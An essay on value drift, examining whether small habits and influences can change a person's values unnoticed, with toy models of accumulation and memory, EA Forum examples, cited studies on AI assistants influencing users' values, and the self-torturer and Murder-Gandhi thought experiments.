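# Whether Small Habits and Influences Can Change an Agent's Values Without Its Noticing

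## What the question asks

Value drift is change over time in what an agent values that the agent did not choose as such. The agent is usually a person, but the term seems to have started with machines. Marisa Jurczyk, who wrote her undergraduate thesis on value drift, traces the term to online discussions of AI safety. It then spread to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and who therefore have a stake in whether they will still want to in ten years. Some changes in values are sudden, as in a religious conversion or after a brain injury. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished drifting from both conversion and the big decisions by which people transform themselves. One worry about drifting is that many influences, each too small to notice, could add up to a large change that the person never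 notices. Some of those influences might be habits that the person took up on purpose.

A commenter on Toon Alfrink's Effective Altruism Forum post *Against value drift* worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme wealth disparities. They saw these disparities so regularly that they found it hard to feel the frustration they once had, though they had not come to believe that the disparities mattered less. The change felt to them like hedonic adaptation (the fading of an emotional response to something that stays around), and "value drift" seemed to them a good name for it.

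### Whether the values changed at all

Somebody replied that it was the wrong name. They argued that the Bay Area resident still had the same values but was expressing them differently because the resident's circumstances had changed. Their evidence was that the resident was worried, which they said would not be the case if the resident's values had really changed.

That argument is too strong. Taken strictly, it implies that nobody can be troubled by a change in their own values, because being troubled would show that no change had happened. The argument does count against a complete change. But someone who cares half as much as before may still care enough to worry, and a person can also remember having cared and regret that they no longer do.

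The resident replied with a question: if they felt as if they valued the welfare of distant people but stopped giving to global poverty charities, would they still value it to the same extent? They added that in their own case, their outward behaviour had not changed. They had lost an emotional signal, and without it their values had become harder for them to read.

A person's behaviour, beliefs or feelings can change while their values stay the same. Someone who stops donating because they took a pay cut to work for a charity has not stopped caring about what the donations were for. Darius Meissner's *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* uses "lifestyle drift" for changes in circumstances that make it harder for someone to act on their values, and "value drift" for changes in the values or the motivation. Jurczyk imagines someone who tries to do good first through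 prayer, then through service and later through political activism. This person may value helping others just as much throughout but have changed their mind about what helps. Similarly, a paramedic who no longer feels sick at the sight of an injury hasn't necessarily stopped caring about the injured.

The Bay Area resident mainly reported dulled feeling. It is hard to tell from a few paragraphs whether a value had changed as well. It would help to know whether they now chose differently where wealth disparities were at stake, such as in voting or taking a job, and whether a year somewhere else brought the frustration back. Dulled feeling can still do harm, because someone who decides by feeling will in time decide differently if the feeling fades. The resident described emotions as a useful shortcut in making decisions and preferred not to spend effort overriding them.

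Alfrink's post had made the general sceptical case that most people who drop out of effective altruism do so because their incentives changed, and that "incentive drift" describes this better. One reader objected by naming people who defied the incentives around them with little hope of gain, among them Irena Sendler, who smuggled children out of the Warsaw ghetto, and Sophie Scholl, whom the Nazis executed for distributing leaflets. The reader said that one can always invent some strange preference that makes such people self-interested, but that it is simpler to suppose they valued something besides their own wellbeing. These examples show that incentives do not fully account for people's values, but they leave open what happens to those values when the incentives change for good.

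Another reader treated the incentives as a possible cause and the changed values as the result, which seems right. "Only the circumstances changed" is then no longer a rival explanation. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit better with those of the society they have joined. If so, circumstances can change people's values. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* goes further and counts it as drift whenever something other than an agent's current values determines how those values extend to unfamiliar situations. On this view, a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to put an agent at risk of drift, and the Bay Area case might count as drift even as the sceptic describes it.

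### Terms

Jurczyk gives the usual definition of values as what individuals perceive to be important in life. This section uses a slightly tighter definition, in which a *value* is something an agent treats as worth pursuing for its own sake across many situations. Values are more general and lasting than momentary preferences. Jurczyk describes how she might value frugality, so as to have more to give to charity, and lose sight of it when her best friends propose an expensive trip. Agreeing to one such trip would reflect a preference. If she agreed to every trip for five years and stopped feeling any conflict about it, her values would begin to look different.

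A *habit* is something an agent does with little deliberation in a familiar situation because it has done it there repeatedly. People slip into some habits and adopt others deliberately, occasionally for the sake of their values. Meissner suggests keeping up small habits of doing good, such as giving a little money every year, even if they do only a little good, because they may help a person keep thinking of themselves as altruistic. He offers this tentatively, as something he expects to help him. His suggestion depends on small repeated acts being able to preserve a value, and anyone who accepts that they can should probably also accept that other small repeated acts can change one.

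A *step* is one small influence together with the change in values it produces. An example is one more walk to work past a row of tents and a row of sports cars, along with any slight loss of concern it causes. An agent's *threshold* is the smallest change it can detect with the comparison it uses. Someone who compares today's values with yesterday's may miss a change that would be obvious if they compared today's values with a diary from ten years ago.

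*Value drift*, as defined at the start, does not imply that the change is bad. The EA Forum entry *Value drift* covers any change in the values of an individual or a community, while Meissner uses the terms value drift and lifestyle drift together for changes that would prevent someone from doing most of the good they could otherwise expect to do in their life. People who argue over whether drift is common or harmful are sometimes just using different definitions. To judge a change, this report uses a separate term, *endorsed change*, which means one that the agent would approve of if it saw the whole change and what caused it.

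### Four claims in one sentence

The University of Texas publishes teaching material on ethics, and one of its pages, Ethics Unwrapped's *Incrementalism*, puts the worry in a single sentence: as people's behaviour changes a little at a time, their ethical standards slip without their being aware of it. Most people will recognise the idea, and it may well be true. But a good deal has to hold for it to be true:

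1. Small influences move values.
2. The movements add up.
3. The total is large.
4. The agent does not notice.

Each of the first three claims can be true while the next is false. A daily annoyance might change how someone acts that afternoon without changing their values. Or it might change their values a little, only for the next day's influence to reverse the change (when small changes accumulate and when they cancel is partly a matter of arithmetic). Or the changes might all go in one direction and still have very little effect. The Bay Area resident could become permanently somewhat less bothered by inequality, and still vote and give as before. The claim about noticing can be false whether or not the others are true. People tend to assume it once they have accepted the rest, as if a change made of tiny pieces had to be invisible as a whole.

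A reader of Meissner's post described a change that looks like a counterexample. This person had left a job at a charitable organisation to train as a nurse practitioner. Their new classmates mostly wanted a comfortable living and the chance to help people. The idea that one more clinician makes less difference than clinicians believe was threatening in that company, so the reader avoided bringing it up. They learned how private practices expect people to dress. A long relationship ended with someone who had understood their views on simple living, they began dating other professionals in an expensive city, and they found themselves thinking about spending more of their income on self-presentation. None of this amounts to much taken singly, except perhaps the break-up. "I can tell you my values drifted," the reader wrote. They had kept effective altruism in the back of their mind the whole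 time, and had long worried about giving in to consumer culture. So if we take the account at its word, small influences moved this person's values, the movements added up, and the person noticed. (They also expected to put salary first in their next job because of student debt, more than they would have liked. That part sounds like circumstances.)

### What an agent can fail to notice

An agent whose values change can miss the individual steps, the total change, or the cause, and can miss one without missing the others. The Bay Area resident missed the steps, since they describe no particular day on which they cared less than the day before. But they noticed the total by comparing what they felt now with what they remembered feeling. They also had a theory of the cause, which may or may not have been right. Someone else might remember every compromise they made at work but miss the total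 because they never considered the compromises together.

Psychologists have found something similar in much shorter episodes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced their response, sometimes unaware of the response, and sometimes unaware that the stimulus affected the response. The parallel with steps, totals and causes is loose, because they studied mental processes such as judgement, not slow changes in values over years. But the evidence does give a reason to distrust people's explanations of why they changed, even when they are right that they changed.

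Jurczyk thinks changes in values are particularly hard to notice. People can notice when their behaviour falls short of their values, but their values can't fall short of themselves in the same way. Since people's values are by definition what they find important, they will tend to think well of whatever values they have, good or bad. She infers that a slide from conventional values into unethical ones might be the hardest change for people to see in themselves, and a change of lifestyle the easiest, though even that will often go unnoticed. She reasons from a definition and from known self-serving biases, and doesn't claim to have measured this. The Bay Area case adds another difficulty, because the feeling that faded was the one the resident would have used to check whether they still cared.

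The kind of change also matters. Jurczyk separates "hierarchical" value drift, in which a person keeps a value but changes its priority, from "transformative" value drift, in which the person loses a value or gains a new one. One person she interviewed said that they had mainly come to value their health and sanity a lot more, rather than to value effective altruism less. A reordering like that should be easier to miss than an outright loss, because the person would still list the same values as five years ago. The difference appears only when they have to choose which of two values to spend an evening or some money on, and people can go a long time without facing such a choice, or explain each one away as an exception.

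### Why it matters, and why it may be fine

People who want to keep their values can lose a lot if those values change. Meissner argues that most of the good an altruist could do lies years or decades ahead, once they have built up expertise, so someone who loses the motivation before then loses most of what they might have achieved. He says that losing it would be a "small moral tragedy" to his present self. That holds whether or not he saw the loss coming, but if he doesn't notice it, he also has no chance to object. By the time anyone asks whether his values have changed, he will be judging by the new ones and will probably approve of them. As a precaution, Meissner suggests writing to your future self with a list of the value changes you would accept, such as those that come from being better informed, so that your later self finds it harder to rationalise the others.

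Such a list would have to cover causes as well as results. In Jurczyk's 2019 forum thread *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a commenter called Larks sorts the causes of value change. You might think hard about two conflicting values and put one first, which your current values would probably endorse. Your values might also change because you were hit on the head, because years of propaganda wore you down, or because part of you registered that an opinion was high-status. Larks suspects, from pessimism rather than data, that careful thought is rare and that most changes that seem to result from it really come from propaganda or status. Still, if even some cases are like that, a person who mistakes the cause can sincerely approve of a change they would reject if they understood it.

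On the other hand, people's values also change gradually as they grow up. Hardly anyone decides at fourteen what to care about at forty, and few would want to be held to such a decision. The EA Forum's entry on value drift acknowledges that we may become wiser over time. A commenter on Alfrink's post pointed out that becoming altruistic can look like value drift to people who hold one's former values, and another thought that a person who never changes in the face of new information is "more dead and static". The Bay Area resident had no objection to valuing different things as a result of learning something, but complained of having changed without learning anything.

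Even full knowledge of a change does not always settle whether it was good. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child, over time became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. He had disapproved of the change when he foresaw it, but apparently approved once he could see the whole of it. Ullmann-Margalit wonders whether he chose right, and responds with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Anyone who calls such a change endorsed therefore has to say whether they mean by the person before it or the person after it.

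## When small changes add up and when they do not

Suppose a person's concern about inequality could be placed on a numerical scale, and something in their life moves it by 0.01 units a day. After a year, it might have moved 3.65 units or hardly at all, depending on whether the daily changes all go in the same direction or mostly cancel out. These numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured such daily changes in real people.

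### One-way, random and self-limiting change

If every daily step of 0.01 goes in the same direction, the total after a year is 365 × 0.01 = 3.65. People who worry about value drift usually have this case in mind.

If the direction of each step is random, as if the person tossed a coin every morning, most of the steps cancel. The typical distance from the starting point is then the size of a step times the square root of the number of steps, which is 0.01 × √365, or about 0.19. (Roughly one person in three would end up further away than that.)

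Most real influences probably fall in between. If 55 steps in a hundred go one way and 45 the other, the average push is 0.001 a day, or 0.365 over a year, which outweighs the random scatter. With 51 and 49, the push adds only about 0.07 in a year, which is less than the scatter. The push would still catch up after about seven years, because a steady push grows in proportion to time and the scatter grows only with the square root of time. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states a similar condition for language models that learn from another model's output. Slight preferences in the training examples produce a sustained drift only while the signal favouring them stays stronger than the fluctuations around it. A training run may end before a weak push outweighs the scatter.

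Now suppose that all the steps go the same way, but a restoring pull takes back 5% of the distance from the starting point each day. When the value has moved 0.1, the pull takes back 0.005, half of the 0.01 that the push adds. At 0.2 the pull takes back all of the push, and the value stops moving. In general, the value levels off at the push divided by the pull, here 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. It gets halfway there in about two weeks.

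| Kind of change | After one year | After four years | If the influence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 3.65 | 14.6 | The value stays where it is |
| Random (typical distance) | 0.19 | 0.38 | The value stays where it is |
| One-way, with a 5% restoring pull | 0.2 | 0.2 | The value returns, halving the distance about every two weeks |

A change can also limit itself without anything pulling it back, because an influence may lose its force as people get used to it (habituation). If the first day's step is 0.01 and each later step is 1% smaller than the one before, the total after a year is about 0.97, and it can never exceed 1. When the influence ends, the value stays where it is.

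At least one study has measured values shifting and then going back. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Immediately afterwards, those who had chatted put more weight on personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones, than those who had only read. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero.

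That result may reflect something weaker than a strong restoring pull. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgement. If the chat only brought some values to the front of people's minds, their underlying values never moved and did not have to return. The experiment also can't rule out that tiny changes add up. With fifty people in each group, it was too small to distinguish a lasting effect of 0.01 per conversation from no effect, and effects of that size might accumulate. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier thirty-minute exercise, aimed directly at people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

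### Whether to expect small effects to accumulate

Psychologists have been arguing about whether small effects add up since 1985, when Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's true batting average explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single at-bat. Better players still end up well ahead over many at-bats, so Abelson advised against dismissing tiny effects. Other psychologists have since used his example to argue that small effects in their own field will probably add up too.

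Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, reply that Abelson's example is as favourable as possible. Over enough at-bats, he was using the batting average to predict itself, so it ended up explaining everything. They contrast this with extraversion and holiday spending, which have a correlation of 0.06 in any one season. If nothing else about people's spending were stable, extraversion would in the long run explain all the differences in spending between people. But income also matters and is fairly stable. If half of its influence persists from year to year, extraversion's share levels off at about 6%. A measured effect can even shrink with time. For example, someone having a good day may rate themselves as both happier and more sociable, and the part of the correlation that comes from good days won't last.

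Their subject is how much of the difference between people an influence explains, whereas value drift concerns how far one person moves. In the toy model, a steady push of 0.01 a day contributes 3.65 units a year regardless of other influences. But some of a person's other steady influences may push the other way. If someone's colleagues push by 0.01 a day and their family pushes back by 0.008, the year's total is 0.73, a fifth of what someone who had studied only the colleagues would expect.

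So it seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect accumulates, as Berggren and Flake do. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* asks for evidence of accumulation, or at least a falsifiable argument that accounts for habituation. In one much-disputed field, the evidence points against accumulation. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, a meta-analysis of studies that followed young people who played aggressive games, found smaller effects on aggressive behaviour in studies that covered longer periods. It suggests that the effect is either short-lived or was never real. An earlier meta-analysis had found some sign of the opposite, though only under one of two statistical models. These studies measured behaviour, and someone's values might change while their behaviour stays the same, but if small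 effects generally accumulated, one would expect to see it here.

### When the agent notices

Now give the person in the toy model a threshold for noticing of 0.1, and let the drift be one-way, at 0.01 a day.

If they compare each day with the day before, the difference is always 0.01 and they never notice it, even after a year, when the total change is more than thirty-six times the threshold. (The self-torturer, a character in a philosophical thought experiment who turns up a painful current in increments too small to feel, is in a similar position.) If they compare each day with a fixed record, such as a diary entry from the first day, they notice the change after about ten days.

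Most people don't keep such a record and have to rely on memory, and their memory of their old values may shift towards their present ones. Testing this would take studies that follow people for years, but the consequences are easy to work out. If the memory moves a fraction *r* of the way towards their present values each day, the gap they feel grows by 0.01 a day as their values change and shrinks by *r* times its current size as their memory shifts. The gap levels off when these two amounts are equal, at 0.01/*r*. If *r* is 0.2, it levels off at 0.05 and the person never notices. If *r* is 0.05, it rises towards 0.2 and crosses the threshold after about two weeks.

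In general, one-way drift stays hidden when the size of the daily step divided by *r* is below the threshold. Comparing with yesterday means *r* is 1, and comparing with a fixed record means *r* is 0, in which case the gap grows without limit. The condition depends on how fast the values move compared with how fast the memory follows, not on the total change. The Bay Area resident relied on memory and still noticed, so their memory must have lagged far enough behind for the gap to show.

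The value *r* = 0.2 is arguably too high, since it means that memory covers half the distance to the present in about three days, and people rarely forget their earlier politics that fast. With a slower memory, drift can still go unnoticed, but it has to be slower too. If *r* is 0.01, memory takes about ten weeks to cover half the distance, and any drift slower than 0.001 a day stays hidden. Drift just below that rate still adds up to nearly 0.365 in a year, more than three times the threshold, and nearly 3.65 in ten years.

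Self-limiting change is harder to notice than one-way change. An agent whose memory has *r* = 0.05 would notice a one-way drift in two weeks. For the value that levels off at 0.2, the gap between the value and the memory peaks at under 0.08 around the twentieth day, then closes as the value slows down and the memory catches up. The agent doesn't notice the change because the gap never reaches the threshold, even though the value has moved by twice that amount for as long as the influence lasts.

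The same algebra appears in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), which models people who use personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and corrects a fixed fraction of the estimate's error at each step. When the user's values move at a steady speed, the estimate trails them by that speed divided by the fraction. Users rely on their assistants as long as this gap is small. This can lead to what the paper calls a "trust trap", in which user and assistant stay close to each other while both fall behind a changing society. With the default settings, the formulas leave the user forty steps' worth of change behind society, compared with twenty without the assistant's influence. But the user's reliance depends only on the gap between user and assistant, which is ten steps' worth.

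Tomašev and colleagues worry about values that change too slowly, so they see the assistant's pull towards the user's past as a problem. That pull would give only limited protection to somebody who wanted to keep their values, because the estimate it pulls towards also moves. In the toy model, a 5% pull towards a fixed starting point holds the total drift at 0.2. If that point instead moves 5% of the way towards the person's present values each day, the drift continues at half speed and reaches about 1.9 by the end of the year. Friends and partners can exert this kind of pull, since they hold a person to earlier values but also change along with them. They can also leave, and in the model's terms, the trainee nurse practitioner's break-up removed part of the restoring pull.

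### Limiting the total

One response to the risk that small changes add up unnoticed is to limit them from outside. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several constraints on AI systems that shape what people want, including one called "bounded influence". It measures the divergence between a person's expected preferences under the system and their expected preferences under a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The constraint limits both the divergence at each step and the sum of the divergences over the whole period.

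Kanwal and Tran describe the limit per step as a limit on the speed of change. On its own, a speed limit does little to prevent gradual drift, because a rule that allows 0.01 a day also allows 3.65 a year. An inspector who checked only the daily change would miss this drift, just as a person who compares today only with yesterday would. However, the formula is stricter than the description, since it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. If the baseline is no change and the limit is 0.1, a drift of 0.01 a day in one direction reaches the limit after ten days.

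The budget adds up the daily distances, so it counts how long a person has been away from the baseline as well as how far. With a budget of 3.65, the one-way drift would exceed it on the 27th day, at a distance of 0.27. A person who moved by 0.1 on the first day and then stayed put would exceed it on the 37th. That may be reasonable if the worry is about living for a long time with values one would not otherwise have had, but it differs from a limit on how far someone's values may move.

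The formula also compares averages. If a system pushed someone hard in a direction chosen by coin toss, the divergence would be zero because the two possible outcomes average out to the baseline, even though the person would have moved either way.

How much change a limit allows depends on the baseline. If the designers reset it every month to wherever the person has got to, a limit of 0.1 allows 1.2 a year. If they keep the starting point as the baseline, they may count changes that the system did not cause. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) simulated populations of language models and tracked their average stance on eight claims. With no campaign running, the averages still drifted, by amounts from −0.15 on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to +0.15 on vaccination and childhood mortality. On the MMR vaccine, about two fifths of the raw change in runs with competing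 campaigns was drift of this kind, which anyone measuring from the starting point would have attributed to the campaigners. A diary can likewise show someone how far they have moved in five years, but not how much of that came from their job. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

### When choices feed the drift

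In the toy model, the push comes from outside and stays the same size. But people also choose many of their influences, and a changed value can change the next choice. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) models this for curiosity. It proposes that a person deciding whether to pursue a question weighs four things: how much uncertainty the answer would remove now, what it takes to get the answer, what it might lead to later, and the value of leaving the question open. The weight the person gives each one can drift.

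The drift works in two stages. The model keeps a running average of the questions a person has recently resolved, including how much time and effort they took and whether they opened up new ones. Each weight then moves a fraction of the way towards a target, which depends partly on that average and partly on the person's surroundings. This resembles a restoring pull, but the target need not be where the person started, and it moves with their experience, which depends on the questions the weights led them to ask. Someone who gets many easy answers that open up no new questions may come to care more about quick resolution, mind effort more, and care less about what a question might lead to, which makes the next easy question even more appealing.

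Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quick question scores 2 points higher than a hard one on immediate resolution, takes 3 points less effort, and scores 4 points lower on later returns. If the weights on resolution and effort each rise by 0.01 and the weight on later returns falls by 0.01, the quick question becomes 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.09 more attractive relative to the hard one. But easy answers might also leave a person with energy to spare, so that they mind effort less. If the weight on effort falls by 0.03 instead of rising, the hard question gains 0.03 overall. Two people who ask the same number of questions a day could therefore drift in opposite directions. Monosov allows for both outcomes and does not predict that easy answers always make people less curious.

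It is unclear whether these weights are values. Caring for years, across many subjects, about where a question leads seems to count as one. But Monosov warns that the weights may drift because the environment has changed or because the same preferences are being expressed differently, which is what the sceptic said about the Bay Area resident. Nobody has tested the model yet. Monosov suggests varying the kinds of questions people ask, then observing which ones they choose over the following days.

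### What researchers would have to measure

To tell whether small influences are adding up in a real person, researchers would need to know the direction of the steps, the strength of any restoring pull, and whether and how the person's standard of comparison changes. The steps may be too small to measure one by one, but researchers can infer their direction from how the total change grows over time. In the toy model, random and self-limiting change are almost the same size after one year and only a later measurement separates them, so two measurements, one at the start and one at the end, are too few.

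To measure a restoring pull, researchers need to remove the influence and keep measuring the value, as Rahman and colleagues did for a few minutes. For slower changes, they would need to keep measuring for weeks or months. It would also help to know what the value is returning to, because if that point also moves, the pull only slows the drift.

To measure how far a person's standard of comparison has shifted, researchers need a record made at the start and the person's later recollection of the same moment. The difference between the two shows how far the memory has shifted, which lets researchers estimate *r*. Asking people in the fourth year how they felt in the first cannot replace the early record, because their answers come from the memory whose shift researchers are trying to measure. To determine how much of the change a particular influence caused, researchers also need to study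 similar people who were not exposed to it.

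## Two thought experiments about going one step at a time

In the toy model, the person doesn't choose most influences. But people also take small steps on purpose, each for a decent reason, and end up somewhere they would have refused to go all at once. In the two standard thought experiments, a man turns up an electric current running through his own body, and Gandhi takes pills that make him slightly more willing to kill.

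### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) imagines a medical device that passes an electric current through its wearer. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and earn $10,000, but he may never turn it back. At the start of each week, though, he can try any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was, so he can find out in the first week what 1,000 feels like.

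The pain feels bad enough that the man would give back the whole $10 million to be rid of the device. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain can ruin his life without being extreme at any one moment, because it never stops.

Take any two neighbouring settings, *n* and *n* + 1. They feel the same, and *n* + 1 comes with an extra $10,000, so he prefers *n* + 1. That holds for every *n*. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. If his preferences were transitive (meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), he would have to prefer 1,000 to 0. In fact he prefers 0 to 1,000. With ≻ for "he prefers this to", his preferences run in a circle:

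1,000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 1,000

None of these preferences looks foolish. But if he acts every week on the one that applies, he spends nineteen years making himself miserable.

Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like this man in one way or another. White's example is a doughnut shop on his way to the train. However many doughnuts he has already eaten, one more makes practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to policy: a slightly higher tax on flights puts some people out of work and does almost nothing for the climate, but a government that judges every measure in isolation repeats the self-torturer's mistake.

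*Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) replaces the money with euphoria. Once a day, the man may permanently raise his chronic pain by a notch in exchange for a short burst of euphoria. This avoids a complication in the version with money, where ten thousand dollars matters less to someone who already has five million, so perhaps the later turns aren't worth it.

### Why he should stop

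Nearly everyone agrees that the self-torturer should turn the dial for a while, get rich, and stop before it hurts much. It is harder to explain why stopping makes sense when he judges that one more turn would leave him better off.

Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. Suppose he chooses 300. When he gets there he will want to go on to 301, but he knew from the start that he would, so he has learned nothing that justifies changing the plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that a man who abandons his plan should expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

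Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask why he should expect that, since a sensible person has every reason to think he will stop somewhere short of agony. And suppose he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. He is $10,000 better off, with a pain he can't tell from the one he planned, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. White has a different objection. A man who never makes a plan, trusts himself to stop in time and ends up at 1,000 has broken no plan, yet he has plainly gone wrong, and in the same way as a man who had a plan and ended up there. *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* raises a more general doubt. It argues that the main arguments for thinking it can be rational to resist temptation fail if the standard of rational choice is the person's own preferences among the options. By that standard, the man at 300 who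 wants 301 ought to choose it.

White's own solution is that what the man ought to do at each setting depends on which plans he could reasonably have adopted at the beginning, whether or not he actually adopted one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman start instead from projects like writing a book. The writer has to put in many hours, but no particular hour is necessary. On a Sunday afternoon she can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she reasons that way every time, she will never finish it. They call such a project vague because nothing settles exactly what counts as a good enough book or how much work it takes. A vague project requires her to do enough work over the whole period, and it permits her to work at a given moment even when she would rather read and the article would do no harm. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice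 in it is. On this account, the self-torturer has two projects, living a relatively pain-free life and making a decent amount of money. He may refuse the money at some turns to limit his pain, but he must accept it at others to make enough. He is rational if he achieves both to an acceptable degree.

This also explains why it matters that the offers are repeated. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Trustworthy experimenters offer him $100,000 to accept a single injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. He should surely take it, even if a self-torturer in as much pain would be right to stop.

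### Whether it is only the paradox of the heap

If a thousand grains of sand make a heap, taking one away still leaves a heap. But repeat this often enough and five grains make a heap, which is false. The premise that one grain never makes the difference must therefore fail somewhere, even if nobody can say where, or there is no fact about exactly where. Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that "one more turn is always worth it" is a premise of the same kind. ("Sorites" is the old name for the heap paradox.)

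Elson first puts numbers on the case, supposing that each turn of the dial adds 5 units of value from money and that the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each turn. With the functions he picks, the tenth turn is worth taking because it adds only a little over 4 units of pain, but the eleventh adds nearly 6 and is not. A man who knew all this would stop at 10 and would need no theory of plans or projects. From 16 on, he would wish he had never started. The numbers are arbitrary, but Elson argues that the real self-torturer's net value rises and falls in roughly the same way, without a sharp peak. Over a range of settings, it is vague whether another turn is worth it. He should stop somewhere in that range, and no setting within it is clearly better than the others.

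Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison. They replied that the self-torturer asks at each turn whether a little more pain is worth the money, not whether the pain has become unbearable. Elson accepts this description but says that a heap paradox can also arise about whether more pain is worth the money. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum still resists the idea that there must be a last moment at which someone can stop listening to the radio without spoiling a cake.

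Elson seems to be right that "always worth it" can be false even if nobody can identify the turn that isn't worth it. But his curve assumes that every turn hurts a bit more than the last. He admits that if the man can't feel any difference from a turn, it is hard to see how refusing $10,000 for it could be justified, because pain is bad only insofar as it feels bad. He thinks nobody, himself included, has given a full account of that version.

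Chrisoula Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks the usual way of putting the puzzle is misleading. It is usually put as a complaint that the man at 1,000 has ended up low in his own ranking, but his preferences run in a circle, so the ranking has no bottom. Andreou relies instead on the way people sort options into categories such as good, poor and terrible, as well as comparing them with each other. A life at 1,000 is terrible, and a life at some low setting with a fair amount of money is good. On her view it is irrational to end up in a worse category than one had to, even if every comparison along the way favoured going on. This is probably the most useful account for someone wondering whether their values have slipped, because "is this worse than last week?" and "do I think well of this?" can have different answers.

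Duncan MacIntosh argues that if the man's preferences really are circular, he should go to the maximum. Each move leaves him better off than he was a moment before, so he never harms himself. Andreou quotes this argument in the notes to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* but disagrees with it.

### Telling two settings apart by a third

Quinn wanted steps that the man could not detect by any means, but Tenenbaum and Raffman show that this is impossible. Suppose he can't tell setting 40 from setting 41 when he tries one after the other. During the free trial, he compares each with setting 0. If 40 feels just like 0 and 41 does not, he has learned that 41 is stronger than 40.

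For at least one pair of neighbouring settings, there must be a third setting that feels like one of them but not the other. Suppose there were no such pair. Settings 0 and 1 feel alike, and so do 1 and 2, so 0 would have to feel like 2. By the same reasoning, 0 would feel like 3, and so on up to 1,000. But the man can easily tell 0 from 1,000.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had based a solution on a similar observation. In their version, the man describes each setting many times during the trial, then sees how often he used each description. He might have called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. They argue that he should treat the difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and that at some point the expected extra pain will outweigh the money.

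Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this dissolves the puzzle. The man may care only about how he feels now, not which words he would use on other occasions. The puzzle also remains if every turn is slightly but noticeably worse. In some cases, there is no gradual worsening to detect. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Every decision to smoke is then exactly like the last, so there is no tipping point, and any theory that treats each decision separately implies that one should either always smoke or never smoke. Yet smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly reasonable.

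The result about third settings offers some hope that an agent would notice its values changing. A man who can't detect any difference by comparing neighbouring settings can detect a good deal by comparing each of them with setting 0. But he gets to feel setting 0 again every week. Nobody with drifting values can return to their earlier values in this way, so someone who suspects that they care less than they did at twenty can't make the same comparison.

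### Murder-Gandhi

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist and unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives with the money, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer again.

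Perhaps the original Gandhi would take five pills and stop. But the decision about a sixth would fall to a Gandhi with 95% of the original's reluctance to kill, who cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks that dropping to 90% would be no disaster. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous but no more, each will take five pills, until one of them is killing people.

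If a pill removes 1% of whatever reluctance is left, then 0.99ⁿ of the original remains after *n* pills:

| Pills | Money earned | Reluctance left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | 95% |
| 69 | $69 million | 50% |
| 230 | $230 million | 10% |

Counted this way, the reluctance never quite reaches zero, so whether Gandhi kills anyone depends on how little of it is enough to stop him. Alexander's own round figures of 95% and then 90% imply a loss of one point per pill, which would use it all up after a hundred pills. The argument works with either count because each Gandhi judges the next few pills by his current values.

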